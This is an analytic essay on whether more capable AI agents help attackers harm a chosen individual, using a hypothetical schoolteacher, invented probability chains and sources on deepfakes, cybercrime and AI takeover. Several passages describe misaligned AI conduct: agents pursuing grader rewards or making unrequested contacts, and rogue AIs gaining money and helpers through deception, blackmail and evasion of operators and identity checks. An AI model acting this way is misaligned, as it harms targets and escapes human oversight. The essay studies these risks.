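# Access, leverage and execution as limits on AI attacks against individuals

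## What it takes to harm a particular person

People use artificial intelligence (AI) to harass, defraud, blackmail and defame others. Until recently that meant asking a system for a text, an image or a voice and doing the rest by hand. AI companies now also sell systems that act on a user's behalf by browsing the web, writing to people and paying for things. People disagree about how much this helps somebody who wants to harm one chosen person. Sceptics argue that such an attacker is usually clever enough but lacks a secret to threaten with, a way to reach the victim or a person willing to turn up at the door, and that a better AI provides none of these three. Others reply that a sufficiently capable system can obtain them.

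An ordinary case keeps the dispute concrete. A man wants to ruin a schoolteacher. He knows her name and her school, and they have never met. She is his target, the particular person an attacker means to harm. To drive her out of her job he may need five things:

- A plan: steps that would end in her leaving, in an order that could work, fitted to what he knows about her.
- Access: a working channel to her, or to her accounts, contacts, devices or whereabouts. The head teacher's inbox would count, and so would a group chat that parents read.
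- Leverage: something that gives him power over her. Compromising material is the usual example, but a dependency works too, as when she owes him money.
- Money, for tools and accounts and for intermediaries, the people an attacker pays or persuades to do part of the job, sometimes without telling them what it is for.
- Execution: carrying the harm through in the world. Somebody has to post the video or stand outside the house. In fraud and extortion the last step is cash-out, turning a success into money the attacker can keep.

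Few harms need all five. Defamation needs no secret, since a false story can do the damage, and assault needs the target's whereabouts and someone to commit it but no blackmail material. *How AI deepfakes are humiliating teachers and pupils in British schools* (Combi, 2026) describes a case from some twelve years ago, in which pupils passed round a pornographic film and claimed that Combi's friend, who had just started her first teaching job, was in it. The deputy head and the chair of governors came to her home one Saturday morning and asked her to watch a few minutes of it. The performer looked very like her. She proved that it was someone else, and the school apologised and supported her, but she still resigned. The pupils had no true secret and used no AI or money. They had access to her because they went to her school, and her employers, apparently in good faith, delivered the accusation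 for them.

The pupils were lucky to have a film whose star resembled their teacher. Deepfakes, which are AI-made images or recordings of real people doing or saying things they never did, remove the need for such luck. Around 2015 a deepfake required hundreds or thousands of photographs, according to Mint's *AI supercharges deepfake nudes*, so the people at risk were famous. Some apps now need one picture, and voice cloning needs about ten seconds of audio. Banerji's *Fake AI Images Are Targeting Students and Teachers. Schools Aren't Prepared* (2026) reports that students have used such tools to make videos of principals and other staff making racist remarks. Bart Caylor, who has a commercial interest because his marketing firm helps schools write crisis plans, told Banerji that making one takes no skill, effort or money.

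The man needs almost no leverage or money for this route, and the plan is short. He still needs an audience that knows the teacher and believes him, at least for a while. Some evidence suggests that a school audience could believe him. RAND's *Artificially Intelligent Bullies* (2025) cites a September 2024 survey in which 67% of school staff thought that a deepfake had misled their students, and half thought that one had misled teachers or administrators. Nobody checked these impressions against actual incidents, but they come from the people who would be judging the video.

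Other attacks consist almost entirely of leverage. *This teen was targeted by deepfake nudes* (Duffy, 2026) describes sextortion as deceiving someone into sending explicit images and then demanding money or more images. The attacker has to obtain the leverage before he can use it, which is why schools have long taught pupils never to take or send such pictures. RAND points out that fabricated images undercut that advice, because a pupil who follows it can still find an explicit picture of herself circulating. It is less clear whether a fake gives an extortionist as much power as a real secret, since the victim can truthfully deny it. Combi's friend could prove her denial but still lost her job.

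### Mass attacks and chosen targets

Many online schemes are mass attacks, which go out to a great many people and harm whoever falls for them. If a scam message fools one recipient in ten thousand, a criminal who sends it to a million people can expect about a hundred victims. The same message is of little use to someone who wants to harm a particular schoolteacher, because it has only a one in ten thousand chance of fooling her.

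The attacker also cannot move on to an easier target. If the teacher ignores strangers, he has to find out whom she does answer, and if she has little to hide, he has to find a way to harm her that doesn't depend on a secret. This work makes up much of the per-target cost, which is the labour and money needed for each additional victim once the attack is set up. Mass attacks are profitable because that cost is close to zero. An attack on a chosen person has traditionally taken hours or weeks of somebody's attention, and an AI system that could do this work instead would lower the per-target cost even if it were no cleverer than the criminal.

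Counts of victims often don't distinguish people who were singled out from people who happened to reply. Duffy writes that sextortion has affected thousands of teenagers in recent years and led to multiple suicides, but that total doesn't show how many of them were singled out. Deepfake bullying in schools is a better guide to attacks on chosen people, since the maker nearly always has someone in mind. In October 2024 RAND surveyed a nationally representative sample of American principals, and 13% reported bullying with AI-generated deepfakes in that school year or the one before. Among high school principals, 22% did.

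These figures are limited as evidence about strangers, however. Cybernews' *Cornell 7 reckoning* (2026) attributes more than half of the school attacks it examined to other students. In Scotland, students opened social media accounts in their teachers' names and filled them with sexual and violent deepfakes, and one teacher could not bear to go into the school afterwards. A pupil already has most of the access he needs, because he knows what the teacher looks like, which chats her classes read and which rumours they will believe. A stranger must get all of this from outside, and schools can make that harder. A British working group now urges them to drop full names from captions and to replace close-up portraits with distant or blurred shots. The school cases are therefore good evidence that fabrication has become easy, but much weaker evidence that a stranger can use it to reach the right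 audience.

### Three kinds of attacker

The man in the example intends the harm, and any AI he uses is a tool. He picks the target and accepts the risk of arrest. He also already has a legal identity, a bank account and a body that can travel to her street. The AI's usefulness to him depends on how much of the remaining work it can do.

An AI agent, a system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, can also harm someone while pursuing an unrelated task. For example, a company might tell an agent to get a bad review taken down, and the agent might start writing to the reviewer's employer. The company, as the agent's operator (the person or organisation that sets it up and runs it), may not have expected this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) argues that a model that keeps trying for longer has more chances to take actions nobody wanted. During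 limited internal use of one such model, OpenAI saw kinds of failure that its pre-release tests had missed, and it paused access. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) calls "mission creep" common in OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which in his view pursues whatever an automated grader would reward at the expense of what the user meant. Neither text concerns attacks on named people, but both describe behaviour that might lead an agent to make one its operator never asked for.

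The remaining possibility is an AI with its own aims, which would choose a target for reasons no operator gave it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a small circle of researchers who now place their worst fears about rogue superintelligence in the next few years, rather than perhaps a decade away. It also notes that many of their premises remain hotly contested. Their warnings are mostly about takeovers and mass death, but an AI with such aims might well find particular people in its way. It would face the five requirements from the worst starting position of any attacker, because it has no body or legal identity and would have to obtain accounts and money without being stopped by its operator or by identity verification, the checks that tie an account to a real person.

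The strength of an objection depends on the attacker. "The AI cannot open a bank account" is a serious objection to the story about an AI with its own aims, but a poor one to the story about the man using an AI, because he already has an account.

### AI agents and how long they can work alone

An agent is built around a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. The model reads the state of the task and writes the next action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats. An agent can also start subagents to work on parts of the task. The operator decides which tools to connect, such as a browser, an email account, a terminal for running programs, or perhaps a wallet with money in it. What the agent can reach therefore depends first on what someone has connected, and only then on how capable the model is.

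How long an agent can work usefully without help is disputed. The usual yardstick comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the model completes half the time. This measures the difficulty of the task, so a model may need far less time than the human did. METR updated its results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra finish tasks that take a human about one work week, and that this length doubles roughly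 every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, though the doubling time fits the four months in METR's earlier chart.

Estimates for real work are much lower. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 23% and 13% in March. If these estimates are right, the agents have even odds of success on real tasks at OpenAI that would take a person a few hours at most, far short of a week. Success also varied widely by kind of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models. The September edition found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

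Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses a stricter threshold of 80% success and finds that agents can handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. He estimates that extrapolations from METR's benchmark overstate what agents do inside these companies by a factor of 33 to 41. His sixteen minutes isn't directly comparable to the work week, since an agent that must succeed 80% of the time will always have a shorter horizon than one that may fail half the time. But his own comparison uses 80% on both sides, and the gap is still large. The research group Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion by trying six models on its own work. None met its standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

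All these measurements concern programming and research, which differ considerably from an attack on a schoolteacher. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that benchmark tasks are well defined and self-contained, whereas real jobs often involve other people and goals that change partway through. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's own list of differences: its tasks involve no other autonomous agents, few require the model to economise on a limited resource, and very few penalise mistakes. An attack on a teacher involves all three difficulties. The head teacher may ring the teacher before believing anything, money runs out, and one clumsy message can put the target on her guard or bring in the police. Models also did worse on METR's newer tasks where the work called for judgement, and when METR asked them to design new evaluations, its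 staff found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A time horizon of a week on the benchmark probably corresponds to much less than a week of unaided work against a wary person.

A half-reliable agent can still be useful to an attacker. If attempts are cheap and failures go unnoticed, as they can when searching public records, he can run the agent again or run twenty copies at once. But if he is trying to win the teacher's trust, the first failure may alert her and end his chances, so the same success rate can be far too low.

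### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is a requirement whose absence stops an attack even when every other requirement is met. Suppose the man's scheme depends on finding something compromising about the teacher, and he has a 1% chance of finding it. Even with a perfect plan, the scheme then has at most a 1% chance of succeeding, because an attack that needs several things can't be more likely to succeed than the least likely of them.

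The sceptical position rests on this arithmetic, which is correct for a fixed scheme. But more capable AI might raise the one in a hundred by finding material that the man would have missed, or it might use a different scheme that needs no compromising material, in which case some other requirement becomes the bottleneck. The first approach fails if the teacher has nothing to find, and the second fails if it needs a person on her street whom no one can hire.

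A "nudify" app that turns one photograph into an explicit picture is a narrow tool. It removes one obstacle for anyone who downloads it, and would do so even if AI agents had never learned to plan or use a browser. Cheap deepfakes therefore don't settle the disagreement between sceptics and their opponents, which is about general capability, meaning competence across many kinds of task. Settling it means identifying which requirement is the bottleneck for each kind of harm and each kind of attacker, and whether a rise in general AI capability makes that requirement cheaper or quicker to meet, or more likely to be met, while the target's defences stay the same.

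## The sceptical case that attackers lack means rather than intelligence

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski made the sceptical case in Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), the text of a talk he gave in Zagreb. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had warned that a machine far cleverer than people could take over the world, but his main objection also applies to AI attacks on individuals. The objection still has an audience. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) summarised the talk in June.

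Cegłowski imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get his cat into its carrier. Hawking can model the cat's behaviour and think of ways to tempt it, but if the cat refuses, his greater intelligence can't make it go in. Cegłowski expects the objection that Hawking's disability rigs the example, and replies that an AI would start out in the same position, as a program on a server that "would have to talk to people to get what it wants". He then imagines a muscular Einstein attempting the same task. Einstein can use force, but force has nothing to do with intelligence, and he might well fail anyway. Even organised, well-equipped groups can fail this way. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns set out to massacre emus, but the birds scattered and thwarted them.

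The cat in Cegłowski's example, which Stephen Hawking can't get into a carrier against its will, is in one respect a poor stand-in for a schoolteacher. It can't read a message, owe money or fear for its job, so a clever opponent has very few ways to influence it. The teacher and the people around her can do all of these things. Hawking could also presumably have asked someone else to lift the cat. But that answer concedes a good deal to Cegłowski, because the helper would be doing the physical work, and intelligence doesn't guarantee anyone a helper.

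### Intelligence and power

In *AI as normal technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a similar argument about AI in general. They argue that AI's effects depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and that intelligence "is not the property at stake". Modern humans are biologically similar to their distant ancestors but can change the planet's climate, which Narayanan and Kapoor attribute to knowledge and tools. On this view, the man who wants to ruin the teacher could study her for a year and know more about her than anyone else does, without gaining any power over her.

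Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing, but they disagree with people who fear superintelligence about what happens next. Those people fear that greater capability will give AI systems more power, and that this power will lead to a loss of human control. They mostly doubt that anyone can stop AI systems from gaining power, so they try to ensure that powerful systems won't act against human interests. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather keep capable systems from acquiring much power.

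One of their predictions bears directly on attacks against individuals. They expect that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. They give little weight to existing persuasion tests because the subjects had so little to lose. In some, people only said whether they believed a claim, and in others they gave up at most a bonus of about £20, which went to charity. People give to charity willingly, so by this standard even an AI that raised far more than a professional fundraiser would not refute the prediction.

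The prediction is less reassuring for the teacher than it might seem. To take her savings, the man has to get her to act against her interest, but to get her sacked he has to convince a head teacher, who loses little by believing him and may fear a scandal if she ignores him. Blackmail also avoids the problem, because a threat can make it in the victim's interest to comply.

Narayanan and Kapoor's advice on defence also starts from what an attacker needs besides a clever model. In their example, an attacker uses AI to target an employee of a large company. He gathers what she has posted about herself, writes her a convincing email and uses the password she gives away. No single request has to look malicious, and the model has no information about whether a persuasive email is for marketing or fraud. They therefore argue that the main defences belong downstream of the model, at the points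 an attack has to pass through, such as email filters, browser protections and staff training. (A later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, calls the broader approach resilience.) They think training models to refuse harmful requests is worthwhile, but mostly because it hinders casual attackers.

That friction may matter more than they suggest. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found widespread frustration from late 2024 onwards among users trying to get round AI models' built-in restrictions. Working methods had become hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Hughes and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of claims about AI, call this compelling evidence that the restrictions hinder novices.

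How well downstream defences work depends partly on the attacker's intelligence. Hughes and colleagues point out that many of them recognise patterns that mass attacks repeat, and AI can vary the text so that it looks more human. The example of the company employee is also favourable, since her employer can filter her email and train her, while nobody filters the parents' group chat for false videos of the teacher.

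### An attack as a chain

The sceptical argument is easiest to examine with numbers. Suppose the man's scheme must meet all five requirements, and each has some chance of being met. The figures below are invented, so their size is not evidence about real attacks.

| Requirement | Invented odds | Successes per 1,000 tries if this requirement alone became certain |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.5 | 2 |
| Access | 0.2 | 5 |
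| Leverage | 0.2 | 5 |
| Money | 0.5 | 2 |
| Execution | 0.1 | 10 |

Multiplying the five probabilities gives 0.001, so the attack succeeds once in 1,000 tries. A perfect planner who gained nothing else would succeed twice, while a mediocre planner who found a completely reliable way to carry out the harm would succeed ten times. Making one requirement certain divides the total by that requirement's old probability, so the attacker gains most by fixing the requirement he is least likely to meet. If planning is already among those he is more likely to meet, even a brilliant planner would help him less than fixing a weaker one.

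The multiplication is sound as long as each number is the chance of meeting a requirement once the attacker has met the ones before it. The sceptical conclusion also assumes that better planning doesn't change the other four numbers. In practice, a good planner can switch to a scheme whose other requirements are easier to meet. If better planning also doubled the chances of access, leverage and execution, to 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the attack would succeed 16 times in 1,000 rather than twice. It would still usually fail, but it would be 16 times as likely to succeed as before the planning improved.

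People who assess the risk of computer intrusions use similar chains and have run into this difficulty. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) draws on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and divides representative attacks into stages to find which ones give attackers the most trouble. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) assigns a probability to each step and describes the method's limits. Each step either succeeds or fails, so the model misses partial successes that make later steps easier or harder. And if attackers already succeed at reconnaissance every time, AI can't raise that probability, so the model has to count its help as better odds at another step, such as getting past antivirus software. A sceptic who credits AI only with better planning can likewise miss its effect on later steps.

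The resulting error can be large. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) estimates in two ways how often an AI at the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would complete one kind of network attack. Multiplying the probabilities of the separate phases gives 0.084, while evidence about whole attacks gives 0.60, about seven times as much. The paper doesn't resolve the discrepancy and uses the higher figure for its main totals. The phase probabilities may have been too low, or an attacker who gets through one phase may be unusually likely to get through the next. Network intrusions happen entirely on computers, so the factor of seven doesn't apply to a scheme that needs a person on the teacher's street. The discrepancy is still a good reason to distrust any total that comes from multiplying guesses, including the figure of one in 1,000.

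### Clever people and chosen strangers

Everyday experience gives the sceptics some support. If lack of intelligence were the main obstacle, brilliant people should be much more dangerous to strangers than everyone else is. There are many brilliant people, and some of them must bear grudges, yet few seem to succeed in ruining a stranger they have singled out. The people who ruin somebody tend to be former partners, colleagues or pupils, whose advantage is closeness to the victim rather than brilliance.

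This impression is unmeasured and biased, because the cleverest attackers are presumably the best at making a ruined career look like bad luck, so their successes would seldom be counted. Clever people may also have little desire to harm strangers, or be too afraid of getting caught, which would make such attacks rare even if the means were plentiful.

Research on cybercrime provides firmer evidence that most offenders aren't limited by skill. Hughes and colleagues call coding a fairly marginal skill in cybercrime, where most people reuse existing scripts and templates. A key barrier to growth for many schemes is the boring work of administration, customer management and cashing out, especially while police and companies try to make it harder. RUSI's *Beyond the Hype*, a commentary from a British security think tank, likewise describes most cybercriminals as followers who see little profit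 in inventing anything when their existing methods work. It says innovation in ransomware was largely in business strategy rather than technical capability.

But running a business takes intelligence too. If a criminal scheme stalls because nobody keeps the accounts or answers the customers, an AI that did both would remove an obstacle. In the most extreme scenario that Hughes and colleagues describe, a "crime-gang-in-a-box", one person uses AI agents to do work that now takes a group. They stress that this is hypothetical and would probably still need some human labour. Their evidence counts against the idea that criminals are held back by a lack of exceptional programming skill, but it is much weaker evidence that they have no use for an AI that does administrative work.

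### What should happen as models improve

If attackers lack means rather than intelligence, they should adopt AI quickly for research, writing and code, but slowly for moving money or acting in person. As models improve, successful attacks on chosen strangers should increase far more slowly than the models' capabilities. Whatever AI can't supply should become more valuable to attackers as AI makes everything else easier to obtain.

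In *All the Pieces Matter!*, Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026) closely examine where offenders take up AI. They collected 67,976 posts and 305,048 comments from nine fraud communities on Dread, a dark web forum, covering February 2018 to January 2026. They sorted the communities into six stages: technical capability, stolen data, technique, forged identity, execution, and extraction, which includes laundering and cash-out. Then they searched for 32 terms related to generative AI.

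AI terms appeared in 1.04% of the material on technical capability, but in only 0.05% of the material on execution (three mentions) and 0.04% of the material on extraction (five mentions). At the capability community's rate, the execution and extraction communities would have produced about 67 and 117 mentions, so their small size doesn't explain the gap. The timing also fits the sceptical prediction. The hacking community took up the subject soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, but the first mention under execution came 18 months after the release, and the first under extraction came 27 months after it.

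These counts measure discussion of AI rather than its use. A hacking forum is a natural place to discuss new software, but a money launderer who has a chatbot translate his messages may see no reason to mention it. The forum also covers fraud in general, so it contains little evidence about attacks on chosen people. Sundriyal and colleagues say they can't tell whether the low figures reflect a lasting limit, a delay or the way these offenders talk in semi-public. A delay would weaken the sceptics' case, because the data would then show an early stage of what their opponents expect.

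Discussion of cash-out partly supports the sceptical case and partly weakens it. Posts about extraction drew a median of four comments, more than any other stage, which would make sense if people most need help getting the money out. Sundriyal and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation, since each case combines different funds, countries and tolerance for delay, but they also suggest that a small community may be in the habit of replying. If AI ever becomes widely useful in the operational stages, they would expect to see it in extraction first. A chatbot might help with a problem that people can talk through at length, at least until somebody has to open an account or collect the cash.

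Hughes and colleagues found little disruption in the technical side of cybercrime, but their study also found exceptions that make the sceptical case less reassuring. AI was affecting social media bots and some romance scams, and forum users shared ways of using generated text and images for harassment. In early 2026, people used the image generator of Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent. The tool allowed this without modification.

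The best evidence that AI changes little concerns hacking, while the clearest exceptions include the harms closest to the teacher. A sceptic can explain this, because an abusive image needs few of the five requirements and AI now meets the one that used to be hard. This explanation makes the theory fit the evidence, but it also means that the theory offers little reassurance about harms that have few requirements.

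### What more intelligence is worth

The arguments of Cegłowski and of Narayanan and Kapoor establish that intelligence is not enough for an attacker, and that its value depends on what else he has. They don't show that intelligence is useless to him, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to show this. Narayanan and Kapoor treat capability as a cause of power, and their policy of interrupting the sequence from one to the other would be pointless if capability never produced power. Their history of human technology supports the same reading, since people acquired their tools partly by thinking.

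The chain shows how strong that dependence can be. The teacher's former partner has her address, her private photographs and enough money, so access, leverage and money are all certain. If he has an even chance of making a workable plan and an even chance of carrying it out, he succeeds 250 times in 1,000. Perfect planning doubles the chance of success for both him and the stranger, but it raises his successes from 250 to 500 in 1,000 and the stranger's from one to two.

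Hughes and colleagues found a similar pattern with technical skill. Coding assistants saved time for offenders who could already program, while novices got more use out of ready-made scripts. If the pattern extends to attacks on individuals, people already close to their victims will gain the most from better AI. That would probably fit Cegłowski's view, since he ended his talk by arguing that the pressing questions about machine learning concern how people can exploit other people.

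## The reply that a capable agent can obtain the means itself

The sceptics' opponents argue that a capable AI agent could improve an attacker's access, money and execution as well as his planning. People sell or give away much of what an attacker lacks, and they do it online, so a generally capable agent should be able to obtain it. The man who wants to ruin the schoolteacher, for example, has no friend at her school and nobody to send to her street, but he could try to find both by writing to people and hiring them. He may be bad at this or unwilling to spend the time, but a good enough AI agent would have neither problem.

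Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, includes this ability in his definition of "powerful AI" in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Such a system has no body, but it can give directions to people, order materials and work alone on a task for weeks, with more skill than the most capable humans. A system that couldn't find and instruct a courier wouldn't meet the definition. Part of the dispute is therefore about definitions. Amodei is describing something closer to a brilliant employee with an internet connection than to Cegłowski's Hawking, who has a brilliant mind but no means of moving a cat.

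### Money and helpers

Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whom Cegłowski was answering, argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that people can draw conclusions about what a superintelligence would bring about "without knowing anything about the detailed means" it would adopt. In the same way, a spectator can predict that a chess grandmaster will beat a beginner without predicting the moves. If Bostrom is right, one can argue that an AI would find a helper without saying exactly how. But his argument assumes that the AI has no intellectual peers and that people haven't arranged effective safety measures beforehand. An agent sent after a schoolteacher today doesn't clearly meet either condition, since several companies sell models of similar ability and try to stop customers from misusing them.

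Bostrom describes the means in general terms. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's guide to his chapter on the subject, lists six skills that would matter to an AI seeking control of the world. Three of them would also help against a single person: social manipulation, which wins support; hacking, which can bring in money and hardware; and economic productivity, which earns money honestly. Bostrom calls a skill a "superpower" only if it far exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. An agent attacking the teacher would need far less skill, because it has to outdo only her and the few people who would protect her.

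This lower bar also weakens an objection by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, which the guide quotes. Bostrom traces humanity's dominance to a fairly small increase in brainpower. Davis replies that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and brought no comparable power, so a machine might be far more intelligent than people without dominating them, just as elephants don't dominate mice. This is a good reason to doubt that intelligence leads to world domination, but a weaker reason to doubt that an AI could hire somebody, since people of ordinary intelligence do that every day.

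Holden Karnofsky's argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) doesn't require superintelligence, only AI systems that can do what a person working remotely can do. Such systems could earn money through research and trading. They could also recruit human allies by deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later, and these allies could rent servers and buy property in their own names. Karnofsky adds that renting server time doesn't generally require appearing in person, and that an AI could sign a contract digitally and wire the money if somebody was willing to deal with it.

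Karnofsky's confidence comes largely from the number of AIs he expects. He estimates that whoever built the first human-level system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, using the computing power that had gone into creating it. That many copies could waste much of their effort and still succeed. The man with one agent and a few hundred pounds can't, so Karnofsky's conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to him, although the methods might.

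In Karnofsky's scenario the AIs would also leave most individuals alone. They mostly behave well while they wait for a chance to win, as rebels avoid isolated attacks that are bound to fail. At that stage the AIs endanger people whose cooperation is useful, and he mentions threats against political leaders and the heads of companies that run many AIs. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, describes a fictional AI called Sable that needs 2,000 specialised chips. SuperSummary's guide to the book lists cryptocurrency theft, bank fraud, blackmail and diverted computing capacity as possible ways to get them. Sable would likewise choose any blackmail victims for their use in getting the chips.

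Yudkowsky and Soares address the objection that an AI has no body in their online supplement, under the heading *How will AIs be able to affect us if they’re digital?* An AI could get people to help by paying, blackmailing or tricking them, or simply by asking, and they compare it to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison. They also note that when OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o, large numbers of users who had grown attached to it demanded it back, though the model had not tried to organise them. In another of their examples, a language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that didn't exist, also without trying to.

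In the transcript of a follow-up to Yudkowsky's interview on the podcast *Bankless*, a listener objects that the AI in his doomsday story needs humans to make its virus. Whatever its merits against a story about extinction, the objection hardly applies to an attack on one person. An AI that meant to outlive humanity would have to run the power plants and manufacture its own chips, which a speaker in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* expects to be a pretty late milestone. An agent targeting the schoolteacher would not have to replace the people who run the power plants, or the couriers and head teachers, because they would still be doing their jobs.

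### New odds for the chain

In the sceptics' example, which uses invented odds, the stranger succeeded once in 1,000 tries, or twice with perfect planning. To apply the reply to this example, suppose that a capable agent makes planning and money certain, raises access to 0.6 and execution to 0.5, and leaves leverage unchanged.

| Requirement | Sceptics' example | With a capable agent | Odds multiplied by |
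|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Access | 0.2 | 0.6 | 3 |
| Leverage | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Money | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| Execution | 0.1 | 0.5 | 5 |
| All five | 0.001 | 0.06 | 60 |

The attack now succeeds 60 times in 1,000. No single improvement is larger than fivefold, but the improvements multiply. The sceptics' total was so small because it is the product of several chances, and for the same reason it rises quickly when several of them improve together.

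The new figures are as invented as the old ones, but an agent could reach similar figures without being a genius. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that an AI would have many channels to choose from, and it needs only one to work. If each of four independent routes to the teacher has a 0.2 chance of success, the chance that all four fail is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.59. Similarly, seven independent tries at execution with a 0.1 chance each give about a 0.52 chance of at least one success. An agent that is no better than the man at any single try could therefore get close to the table's figures just by making more attempts.

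Leverage limits the attack in this version. Even if access and execution also became certain, the attack would succeed only 200 times in 1,000, because the agent would have no leverage over her in four cases out of five. This limit doesn't apply to a scheme that needs no leverage. With the agent's other odds unchanged, a false story that reaches the right people would succeed 300 times in 1,000.

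### Possible and reliable

People in this debate often conflate two claims. The first is that an agent could in principle obtain access, money and helpers, which is true if even one route is open, however difficult or expensive. The second is that agents will obtain them reliably, unnoticed, and for an amount of effort and money that the attack justifies. Only the second, if true, would mean that the schoolteacher is in much more danger than she is now.

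The arguments for the first claim are strong, partly because they assume a very capable AI. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, finds their case strongest when they imagine an AI "that can do anything that any human has ever done". People have hired accomplices and earned money under false names, so such an AI can do both. The same reasoning applies to Amodei's powerful AI. Anyone who doubts the conclusion has to doubt that such a system exists or soon will. However, the argument provides no success rate for the agents people can use today.

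An online discussion of *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* shows how easily people assume the second claim along with the first. One participant doubts that a program could become dangerous in the physical world without humans noticing, or even taking part. Another answers that a superintelligence could "presumably" rent out its services covertly to build savings, or manipulate its masters into giving it resources. Renting out services is plausible enough, but doing so covertly is the hard part, and the second participant assumes it without argument.

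The figures of 0.59 and 0.52 assume that the agent is free to try again after each failure, so its odds fall sharply if it is noticed. Suppose each failed try has an even chance of ending the whole attack, because the teacher goes to the police or a company closes the agent's accounts. The agent then gains access within four tries 32% of the time, and succeeds at execution within seven tries 18% of the time. With perfect planning, ample money and leverage still at 0.2, the attack succeeds about 12 times in 1,000. That is twelve times the sceptics' original figure, but a fifth of the rate when the agent could always try again.

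Small attacks are easier to hide than large ones. In the comments on *Superintelligence 8*, one reader predicted that if an AI used its skill at trading to gather a large share of the world's wealth, the world would close the stock markets rather than allow it. An AI that made only the few hundred pounds an attack on a teacher might cost would not provoke that response. But a victim with an AI of her own may be harder to fool. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues, in the context of takeovers, that people facing a hostile AI can ask another one for advice. That helps the teacher once she suspects something, but not while the parents are sharing a video she hasn't heard of.

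Whether an attack is worth its cost depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose each complete attack costs £300, another invented figure. At 60 successes in 1,000 he spends an average of £5,000 per success, and at 12 he spends £25,000. A fraudster after a teacher's savings might accept the lower figure, but would probably go back to mass scams at the higher one. The man who hates this particular teacher has only one target, so he can't average his results over many victims. He pays £300 for a 6% or 1.2% chance of success, and he may think that cheap. An agent too unreliable to support a criminal business could still be worth using for a grudge.

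### Bodies, names and reputations

A sceptic can answer that nearly all the historical examples of recruiting and earning at a distance involve people with a reputation or legal identity that an AI lacks. The clearest case is the jailed crime boss, who had spent years among his men before he went to prison. They knew his face and had seen him reward some people and punish others. His orders worked because he kept that reputation in prison. The remote worker isn't really a stranger either. She has a legal name and former employers who will vouch for her, and the company can sue if she takes the money and disappears.

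Hiring someone requires trust because one side has to pay before the work is done or work before being paid. In lawful business, courts enforce the agreement. Criminals can't sue each other over a broken agreement, so they rely on knowing one another or on the fear of retaliation for cheating. An AI agent that has just opened an email account has no track record and can't credibly threaten to show up in person.

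Understanding AI points out that Enrico Fermi, Leo Szilard and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, yet none of them gained significant political power. Enriching uranium and intercepting enemy messages took resources that governments controlled, and the less brilliant leaders of those governments stayed in charge. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, draws the opposite lesson from similar cases. It accepts that intelligence isn't sufficient for power, but notes that powerful people hire physicists, and that computers "can hire both people and other AIs". The comparison fails because presidents already had power when they hired physicists, whereas an AI starting from nothing would have to use its intelligence to gain power first. The essay makes a stronger point when it says that people already give AI access unprompted, for example by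 letting it answer their emails and text messages.

Yudkowsky and Soares's more recent examples don't fully answer the sceptic's point. The users who wanted GPT-4o back were asking for something they enjoyed, and the people at the parade had come for an evening out. Neither group had to trust a stranger's promise of payment or risk arrest. These cases do show that many people will act on a machine's output when doing so takes little effort and carries little risk.

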